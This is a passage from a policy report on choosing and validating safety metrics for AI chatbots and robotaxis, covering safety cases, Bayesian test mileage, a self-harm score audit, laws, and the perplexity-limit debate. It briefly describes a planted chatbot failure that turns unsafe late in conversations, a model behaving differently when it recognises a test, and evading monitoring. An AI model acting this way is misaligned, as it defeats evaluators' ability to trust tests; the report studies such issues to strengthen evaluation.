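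### Safety cases for frontier AI and their critics

Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to the most capable AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute helped sketch two kinds of argument, one that a model is unable to help with new cyberattacks and another that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to do harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

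Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object to how AI researchers have used them. In their view, many of these cases argue that a finished model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it shortly before release. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case for AI should likewise cover the training data, training methods and later monitoring.

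They also question which harms count. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Sycophancy can cause psychological harm well below that scale, so a safety case could fully meet this standard and still omit everything alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. According to Mylius, Greenblatt also thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce cases that justify high confidence.

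Greenblatt's worry is reasonable when the company that wants to release a model also writes and approves the argument. Other industries have long used safety cases, which shows that engineers find them workable but not that they prevent accidents. Even a short safety case is useful for testing a metric, though, because the developer has to write down what the metric is supposed to prove.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

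Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate before testing starts, and engineers seldom know that much. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a more limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a system meets its design goal. It then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that belief.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's question about driverless cars. The limit, *p*, is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer's goal, *g*, is one hundredth of that. The engineers are 90% confident that the car meets the goal. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly *g* and a 10% chance that it is only just above *p*, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.

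The odds that the car is acceptable are therefore 9 to 1 before the test. For 95% confidence they must be 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^((p − g)n). Setting this equal to 2.1 gives *n* = 69 million miles.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is within the limit |
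|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| No prior belief used (the 3/*n* rule) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Good evidence from before the road test can cut the necessary mileage by three quarters. That evidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, like the circuit eventually added to the Therac-25 to shut off the beam. If the evidence is weak, the test needs more miles than under the 3/*n* rule, because the method uses the worst case for everything the engineers don't know.

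The method is only as reliable as the engineers' 90% confidence. If they are overconfident, 69 million miles will give false reassurance, as Littlewood and Strigini's earlier calculations would suggest. The advantage is that the engineers' belief is explicit, so other people can dispute it.

A software update also weakens the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers were certain that the new version was at least as safe, it would need no further miles to support the same claim. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

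Developers can also use this reasoning to pace a staged release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance that the system will run for a limited period without failing. As the system operates longer without failing, the estimate improves and can justify more exposure.

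### A worked audit of a self-harm score

Suppose a chatbot gets a perfect score for self-harm in a test of only single messages, as GPT-4o did. The developer wants to use the score as evidence that the chatbot is safe for people thinking about suicide.

An easy way to plant a failure is to give a chatbot secret instructions to reply safely at first and give in to unsafe requests after 30 messages. This chatbot always passes a test of single messages, with the same score as a safe one, so passing doesn't show whether a chatbot has this failure.

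Real models give a similar result. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on a published test with clearly unsafe requests, and all seven responded appropriately nearly 100% of the time. On another set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.4% to 44%. Ash had the lowest share. It is a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs Stamatis and several of the other researchers. Testing with longer conversations does not solve the problem by itself, since all seven models also scored nearly 100% on a published test in which a user tries over several messages to get information about suicide methods.

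*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists nine harmful behaviours that can be used in the hazard analysis. The second column below is a judgement based on how a single-message test works.

| Harmful behaviour | Would a single-message score register it? |
|---|---|
| Giving harmful methods or instructions | Yes, if the user asks openly |
| Glorifying self-harm; shaming the user | Usually |
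| Minimising the danger; denying it | Only if one message makes the danger clear |
| Validating harmful beliefs; moving the user towards harmful action | Seldom, if it happens gradually |
| Replacing professional care; replacing contact with other people | Hardly ever |

The score covers the top rows of the table well but the bottom rows badly. STPA's questions about timing and duration show that the score also misses how safeguards weaken in long conversations, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025.

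To validate a metric externally, clinicians can rate the same replies and check whether its scores agree with their judgment. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes such a check of VERA-MH, an automated test that uses simulated conversations. Licensed clinicians independently rated the conversations, and the study found support for the test's reliability. Evaluators also need real conversations, which Stamatis and colleagues had for Ash. Clinicians who did not know the automated results reviewed 600 random conversations and found suicide or self-injury content in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all of those.

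From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash fails to give resources to someone who needs them in at most 0.5% of all conversations. For a person at risk, the failure rate that matters is the one among conversations where the danger is real, and it is much less certain. Ash succeeded in all six of those conversations, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. In a wider search of 20,000 conversations, the researchers found three about self-injury in which Ash gave no resources.

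Giving crisis resources is itself a proxy for keeping users safe. A check for these alone could have counted Adam Raine's conversations as successes, despite the dangerous advice his parents allege he received. During a staged release of a chatbot, clinicians should therefore read whole conversations, and the release should stop after a set number of dangerous replies, whatever else the chatbot said.

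In a safety case, the perfect score would be evidence for the claim that the chatbot is safe for suicidal users. Inferring the claim from the score requires at least three assumptions: that users reveal their intentions openly, that the chatbot is as careful in its fiftieth reply as in its first, and that it does not give way when users push back.

There is evidence against all three. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, based on scenarios by clinicians. When indirect signs of suicide risk came up, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time. That rate did not improve when the instructions said that the user was a teenager and told the chatbot to focus on safety. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit, failures concerning diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage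 points. *MindEval* (Pombal and D'Eon, 2025) reports that chatbots get worse as therapy conversations get longer.

These studies use simulated people and automated graders, so the percentages may not hold for real teenagers. The evidence is still strong enough to refute an argument based on single messages. After release, the developer could track the second assumption with a leading indicator by comparing the share of unsafe replies early and late in long conversations.

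The last step is to calculate how many conversations are needed to support the claim. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in no more than one in 1,000 conversations with people at risk. The 3/*n* rule requires about 3,000 such conversations without a dangerous reply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires about 750 if the developer is already 90% confident that the rate of dangerous replies is 100 times lower than this limit, and about 5,200 if the developer is only 10% confident of that.

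The perfect score adds nothing to the exposure because it contains no conversations, and it should hardly raise the prior confidence because chatbots that fail later also get it. If 1% of conversations involve someone at risk, as in the sample from Ash, finding 3,000 such conversations means searching about 300,000.

The developer should still keep the single-message test, because it takes little effort and detects plainly unsafe behavior, such as a chatbot giving instructions for self-harm to anyone who asks. A low score is a good reason to stop a release, but a high score is only weak evidence that the chatbot is safe to release.

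### Which checks were available at the time

The right test is easy to design after an accident has happened. Much of the evidence in this audit did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, so it would be unfair to blame the company for ignoring it. OpenAI's harder self-harm test and Anthropic's auditing game date from 2025, and the studies of Ash and of simulated teenagers date from 2026.

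The methods were older. Engineers had used safety cases for decades, an STPA handbook had been available since 2018, and Zhao and colleagues had published their calculations in 2020. OpenAI could also have told a model to behave badly late in a conversation and checked whether its score changed. The company had some reason to try this, since early testing had raised questions about longer use.

The same distinction applies to the earlier cases. Boeing had a simulator and knew a sensor could fail, so it could have tested pilots with the alerts a false reading sets off. Cruise could have simulated a person under the car, as it did after the accident. AECL could not have used STPA in 1983, but its previous machine had hardware interlocks, and its engineers could have asked what would happen if the software was wrong.

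Even a check that was available before an accident might not have caught the problem. Mylius's analysis of one AI system includes at least 24 commands, and asking four questions about each gives at least 96 possible problems. A team working before the accident has to choose which of these to investigate, usually with a deadline, while someone who knows how the accident happened can go straight to the right one. To judge a method fairly, researchers would have to apply it to systems whose outcomes are not yet known, record its warnings, and later count both the correct warnings and the false alarms.

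### Failures that nobody has imagined

The most serious objection to all five methods is that people can only plant, list or argue about failures they have thought of. Even a staged release depends on someone deciding what to count. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driverless cars face a practically infinite number of unusual situations. Many are new combinations of ordinary things, such as a stop sign held by a construction worker, who may turn it round to show "slow".

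Dangerous surprises can be common even when each kind is extremely rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs once in a billion miles. A fleet will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. If engineers foresee and fix 100 kinds, the rate falls by only 1%.

Koopman recommends preparing for surprises without trying to predict each one. Driverless car companies already employ remote assistants who help when a car meets a situation it can't handle. For this to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the situation, have enough time and control to resolve it, and rarely make mistakes. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian started moving again after about a twentieth of a second, too soon for remote help. In such cases the car needs a safe default, such as staying where it is until somebody has checked the situation. The company also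 needs enough assistants to handle a power cut or another emergency.

Monitoring can pick up some unforeseen harms if it includes complaints, unexplained injuries and other reports that fit no existing category. Releasing an update to a small share of users first, and being able to withdraw it, limits how many people it harms. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and an unknown fault in an update seriously harms someone in one conversation per million, the fault harms ten people a day, or 50 if the developer takes five days to notice it and withdraw the update. In a trial with 1% of users, the expected number over the same five days is 0.5. However, a trial also produces fewer reports, so the developer may take longer to recognise the problem.

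This approach works only if the developer has a safe version to return to. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, but the version it restored was also too sycophantic. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

Reverting to an earlier version does not undo a death, and some failures could be catastrophic the first time they happen. The best protection against such failures is a barrier that blocks the harm whatever its cause, like the Therac-25's shut-off circuit.

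## Who should choose the metric

The methods above can show that a safety metric is weak, but in many industries nobody requires the developer to use them or act on the results. The law can assign the three decisions behind a safety target (the measure, the value and the test conditions) to the developer, a regulator, a standards body or a combination of these. For AI, the law still leaves most of these decisions to the developer.

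### What the laws leave open

| Rule | What the law fixes | Who fills in the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems must set metrics and thresholds before testing | The developer, guided by technical standards | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Four kinds of risk to assess | The developer, who has to justify it | Voluntary; the duties behind it became enforceable in August 2026 |
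| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The government, if it chooses to set one | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | What counts as a catastrophe | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | The developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |

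The EU's AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants and AI in many medical devices as high-risk. *Article 9* of the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to each system's purpose.

Setting the metric in advance prevents one easy kind of cheating, in which the developer runs several tests and reports only the best result. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each of five plausible tests, independently of the others. If the developer can choose which test to report after seeing all five results, the chance of reporting a pass rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

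But Article 9 does not specify a metric or a value. A company that set a goal of 80% accuracy before testing, as a plaintiff alleges in the TruDi case, would have defined its threshold in advance, and the dispute would be over whether 80% was appropriate. The article also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no standard for judging that. An early draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised that wording as unworkable and warned that such uncertainty could encourage companies to set the limit without a principled reason.

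An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models and names four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company that signs the code defines levels of risk, explains which it considers acceptable, and usually has to bring in outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

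The UK Act's standard of a careful and competent driver is more demanding than "better than the average driver", because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company therefore needs more evidence to show that it meets the standard. By Koopman and Widen's figures, showing that a system matches the UK's average death rate takes about 575 million miles without a death. If careful and competent drivers have half that rate, it takes about 1.15 billion. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which the government must write after consulting businesses, road users and safety groups.

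California's law requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developers choose the thresholds, and the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so the harms alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits fall outside it. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and made the act similar to California's law.

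### What developers know

Developers can replace a bad metric quickly. OpenAI noticed that its older self-harm test no longer distinguished between its models and published results from a harder one about 15 months after launching GPT-4o. If a law had prescribed the older test, companies might still be reporting perfect scores on it. The EU adopted Article 9 in 2024, and no developer has to comply with it before December 2027.

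Some tests also require knowledge that few outsiders have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, describes an exercise in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without an AI model. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. The designer of such a test has to understand both the weapon and the model.

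Competition can encourage good practices. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice attracted them. Amodei reports that those firms then become much more interested in the practice.

Even so, Amodei does not think developers should have the final say. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the essay's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One careless company could endanger the public even if the others were careful.

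Anthropic's waiting period shows how competition can affect a number that a developer chooses. The company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law binding every company could require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used this way. The shorter wait is understandable, since a company that waits alone gives its competitors a lead. But it means even a developer that favours a strict threshold may choose a lenient one for itself.

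David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would leave the choice of metric to developers, according to a September 2026 interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. A developer could then use any metric it liked but would pay for any harm its system caused despite meeting that metric. The EU is adding strict liability for defective software from 9 December 2026, so injured people there will not have to prove that the developer was careless.

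Liability gives developers a reason to look for weaknesses that their official tests miss. It works less well when the cause of an injury is hard to prove, as in the TruDi and ChatGPT cases, or when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and the company has $20 billion. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company's expected loss is only $20 million, so it would have too little reason to pay for better tests.

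### Regulators who rely on the developer

A regulator can impose the same rule on every company, so that no company is at a disadvantage for being careful when others are not. It also has a better claim than a company to decide how much harm is acceptable. In Kaur's calculation near the start of this report, the amount of testing depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a good one. A company's engineers have no special knowledge of that ratio, and other people would suffer much of the harm.

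Regulators often lack the staff to check a metric themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. The FDA also lost many of its AI specialists, and the FAA had left most of the assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. When a regulator depends on the developer's analysis, it may only make official a decision that the developer has, in practice, already made.

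Because regulators answer to the public, their priorities also change after elections. One aim of NHTSA's 2025 framework for automated vehicles is to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers. Voters are entitled to choose that policy, but a company planning a product over ten years may face several different policies.

### Standards bodies and outside evaluators

Technical standards can supply the numbers that laws leave out. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* discusses their role in putting the Act into practice. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system complies with a requirement if it follows an official European standard for that requirement. The people who write these standards may therefore have more influence over the metric than legislators do.

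Standards committees include engineers who know how systems fail, and they can update a standard without a new law. But many of those engineers work for the companies that will have to follow it. Companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which patients' or pedestrians' groups can rarely afford to do. A committee may still produce a strict standard, especially if established companies want to keep careless competitors out, but it is less likely to choose a limit that most of its members' products would not meet.

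Independent evaluators can test a particular system and disagree with its developer. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such disagreement, about a test by the UK's AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. When Anthropic and AISI replayed the situation, newer models began the attack in at most 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that the newer models were behaving better only because they recognised a test. AISI thought the evidence was inconclusive because the newer models mentioned being tested far more often.

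Both readings are reasonable, but they could lead to different release decisions, and at present the developer's reading normally prevails. An evaluator's access also depends on the developer. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand and has not explained why.

Who pays the evaluator matters too. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited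 reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring factory emissions is easier than judging an AI model, so an AI evaluator has more room to favour a client.

### The people exposed to the risk

Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's road tests, and airline passengers could not have known that MCAS relied on one sensor. People in their position have a strong claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, because they bear it and often gain little from it. They do not need to understand the software to make that judgement.

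They may also want a very different limit from the one engineers would choose. Aleksandar Bauranov, who wrote the robotaxi essay, cites research from the 1960s and 1980s that found people tolerate roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Applying that ratio literally to the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would allow robotaxis about one death per 92 billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 billion miles without a death to show that it meets this limit, about 1,000 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

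The ratio is too rough to use as a safety target, but the calculation illustrates how the public can reasonably ask for a level of safety that no affordable test can demonstrate. An extremely strict limit could also keep a technology off the road even though it would save lives overall. A blind person who wants to travel alone may want a different limit from a parent who lives beside a test route, and neither speaks for everyone.

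Consultations and elections give the public some influence, though organised companies usually find it easier to take part. The UK Act, for example, requires the government to consult road users before it sets the principles, but does not give them a veto.

Much of the argument over who should choose the metric concerns knowledge and incentives. Developers know most about how a system works, but they profit from releasing it. The people best placed to say how much harm is acceptable usually cannot tell whether a test would detect that harm.

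### The plans of November 2026

The same argument arose in late 2026 over how to slow the development of the most capable AI. Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November. As Stanton describes it, the plan has five parts:

- Companies assess the risk whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
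- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period like Anthropic's.
- The law also moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan specifies who would run the tests and who could stop a release. It does not set the metric or the level of risk that would be unacceptable, though Amodei wants a defined procedure so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret.

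Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

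Regulatory capture is a real danger. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies might also have close ties to the few experts qualified to test their models. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would reduce the burden on small companies but would not weaken those ties. However, letting each developer choose its own metric gives the industry even more control over it, so the danger of capture is a reason to choose and pay evaluators carefully rather than to do without them.

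Congress has not passed such a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Altman explained that these limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

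Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure such limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most AI techniques draw on abilities a model gains in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is also called the pretraining loss.

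Perplexity therefore measures capability, not safety. A model that predicts text very well may still be deceptive. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain perplexity level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning. The safety of this arrangement would depend mostly on the milestone and on who decides whether a developer has reached it.

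*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes reactions from two METR employees. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. The other employee doubted that it was exactly right but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

The first practical difficulty is comparing companies. David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects described above, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 150. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1.5 and its perplexity is 4.5. If the other splits it into 150 tokens, its loss per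 token is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7, so it appears much more capable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was easy. But the models must also be tested on the same text, which someone has to choose.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

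A metric based on pretraining loss covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions and can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses a score that combines many tests of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also points to the contrast between GPT-4o and o3.

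| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used here for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so the measure would be more informative now.

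Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no effort, for example by changing how it trains the model. Under a capability limit, the developer would want a bad score, unlike in most of the cases in this report, and it is usually easier to worsen a score than to improve it. Manheim agrees that deliberately spoiling the result would be easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

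The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

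In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still gained ability 52% as fast as the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect, but the real one would probably be smaller because companies would move researchers and computing power to unrestricted methods. The estimate also comes from models that were not under any limit, and Ivanov is unsure that it applies to the leading companies.

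### One metric or several

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan's reply listed three things to track alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to a measure of safety, since it makes a misaligned model more dangerous.

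A single metric makes it easier to compare companies and harder for each to advertise whichever result suits it. Several metrics can each catch failures that the others miss, but only if the rule for combining them is strict. In the earlier example, an unsafe system had a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If it has to pass all five, its chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If it has to pass only one, its chance rises to 67%. The stricter rule would also fail 23% of safe systems, assuming each has a 95% chance of passing each test.

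These figures assume that the tests fail independently, but they often don't. Five tests of a chatbot's replies to single messages could all miss the same problem in long conversations. A sixth test that uses whole conversations would add more protection than 20 more single-message tests.

The two companies disagree less than the dispute suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wanted to keep loss as one of several measures. Both companies also have a stake in the choice of measure, because it affects whose models reach a limit first. Their willingness to publish loss figures that help competitors counts in their favour, but it doesn't make either company neutral.

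### Dividing the choice

The choice of metric can be divided among several parties, each making the decisions it is best placed to make. A public body could set how much harm is acceptable, the developer could propose ways to measure it, and an independent evaluator could test whether those measures would detect a dangerous system. Existing and proposed arrangements divide these decisions differently.

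| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable harm | Who chooses the measure | Who checks the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant pill bottles in the US | Government | Government | Anyone can repeat the published test |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | FAA, through limits for each hazard class | Boeing, which chose the class | Mostly Boeing's own staff |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Parliament and the government | The company offers evidence | Government authorities |
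| Amodei's plan | Government | Left open | Agencies or licensed testers |

MCAS shows what can go wrong when a regulator sets the limits and the developer decides which one applies. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure was strict, but Boeing decided, based on its judgement about pilots, that a much looser limit applied. An independent check has to cover how the developer links the measure to the harm, because a strict limit is of little use if the developer can decide that it does not apply.

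Cruise's driverless cars illustrate how the choice of metric might be divided among a public body, the developer and an evaluator. The public body could require that a driverless car cause no more serious injuries than a careful driver, including after a collision. Cruise might propose its crash rate as evidence. The evaluator could then plant a fault that makes a simulated car drive on with a person underneath, and show that the crash rate stays the same. Cruise would have to add a measure that detects the fault, such as the share of simulated pedestrian collisions after which the car stays where it is. The evaluator could show that a measure misses something important without knowing how to build a better car.

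A safety case would be a convenient place to record each side's argument and the conditions under which the approval holds. Brinsa suggests approving a specific combination of a model, its permitted actions and its safeguards, and reviewing the approval if any of these changes. Giving an AI agent access to a production database would then require a review even if the model stayed the same.

The division works only if the evaluator can insist on access and does not depend on the developer for future work. The law must also specify what happens when the evaluator and the developer interpret the evidence differently, as Anthropic and AISI did. Allowing release unless the evaluator proves danger favours the developer when the evidence is uncertain, while holding release until the evaluator is satisfied delays systems that may be safe. The public body should choose between these rules, because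 the choice depends on how harmful a mistake in either direction would be.

These checks take time and money, so they make the most sense where a failure could kill people or spread quickly. A company that has to justify every minor measure to an outsider may also become reluctant to add new ones.

### Investigating robotaxi crashes like plane crashes

However carefully people choose a metric, some of its gaps will show only in use. Bauranov wants regulators to make every robotaxi company learn from each serious accident, as airlines do. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that ice had disabled its speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the aircraft in a stall. Airlines around the world had to train pilots to handle stalls at high altitude, and Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s.

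Robotaxi companies have no such system. Eight months after the Cruise accident, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over. The barrier caught on the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles. As in the Cruise accident, the car moved after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, though it dragged nobody. According to Bauranov, NHTSA's records contain other cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians or pets.

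Bauranov proposes four changes:

1. NHTSA creates a common set of categories for incidents and dangerous behaviour, so that it can recognise the same problem at different companies.
2. Congress lets NHTSA issue orders to all operators. When one company's car shows a dangerous behaviour, the others must test for it, fix it and demonstrate the fix by a deadline.
3. Companies report near misses, emergency braking, sensor faults and remote takeovers as well as crashes.
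4. Independent investigators publish an analysis of the most significant incidents.

The second change is another way to divide the choice. It would let NHTSA define what the car must not do and leave each developer to work out how to prevent it in software.

Cruise's inquiry into its own accident supports the call for independent investigators. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* points out that the law firm Cruise hired, Quinn Emanuel, had both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors, although Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in a later report because General Motors urged it to. Some witnesses were unavailable, partly because Cruise had dismissed nearly a quarter of its employees. The engineering analysis was so heavily redacted that readers could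 not learn how many cameras the car had. The inquiry still revealed a great deal, including the sequence of events that Koopman later used, but the company under investigation had chosen the investigator and controlled what the public could read.

Independent analysis would also help while deaths are too few for reliable statistics. Bauranov counts two deaths in 200 million miles for Waymo up to February 2026 and calls this somewhat better than the rate for human drivers. With so few deaths, the true rate could be as high as about 3.1 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The count also does not show whether Waymo's software contributed to either death. Investigators could determine this from the car's recordings, without waiting for hundreds of millions more miles.

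Robotaxis are easier to investigate than airliners in some respects. Their cameras and logs record what happened, there are only a few companies, and a software fix can reach a whole fleet quickly. Having so few companies also limits the benefit of investigating, because Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides and most of the lessons would come from its own cars. NHTSA would need new legal powers and more staff, but it has been losing people.

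Bauranov suggests "zero repeats" as the goal, instead of zero crashes or fewer crashes than human drivers. That would also be a safety metric, and its value would depend on what counts as a repeat. The Waymo accident repeated Cruise's if the category is "moved after a collision", but not if it is "dragged a pedestrian". A company that defined the categories itself could report zero repeats every year, so NHTSA or an independent investigator would have to define them.
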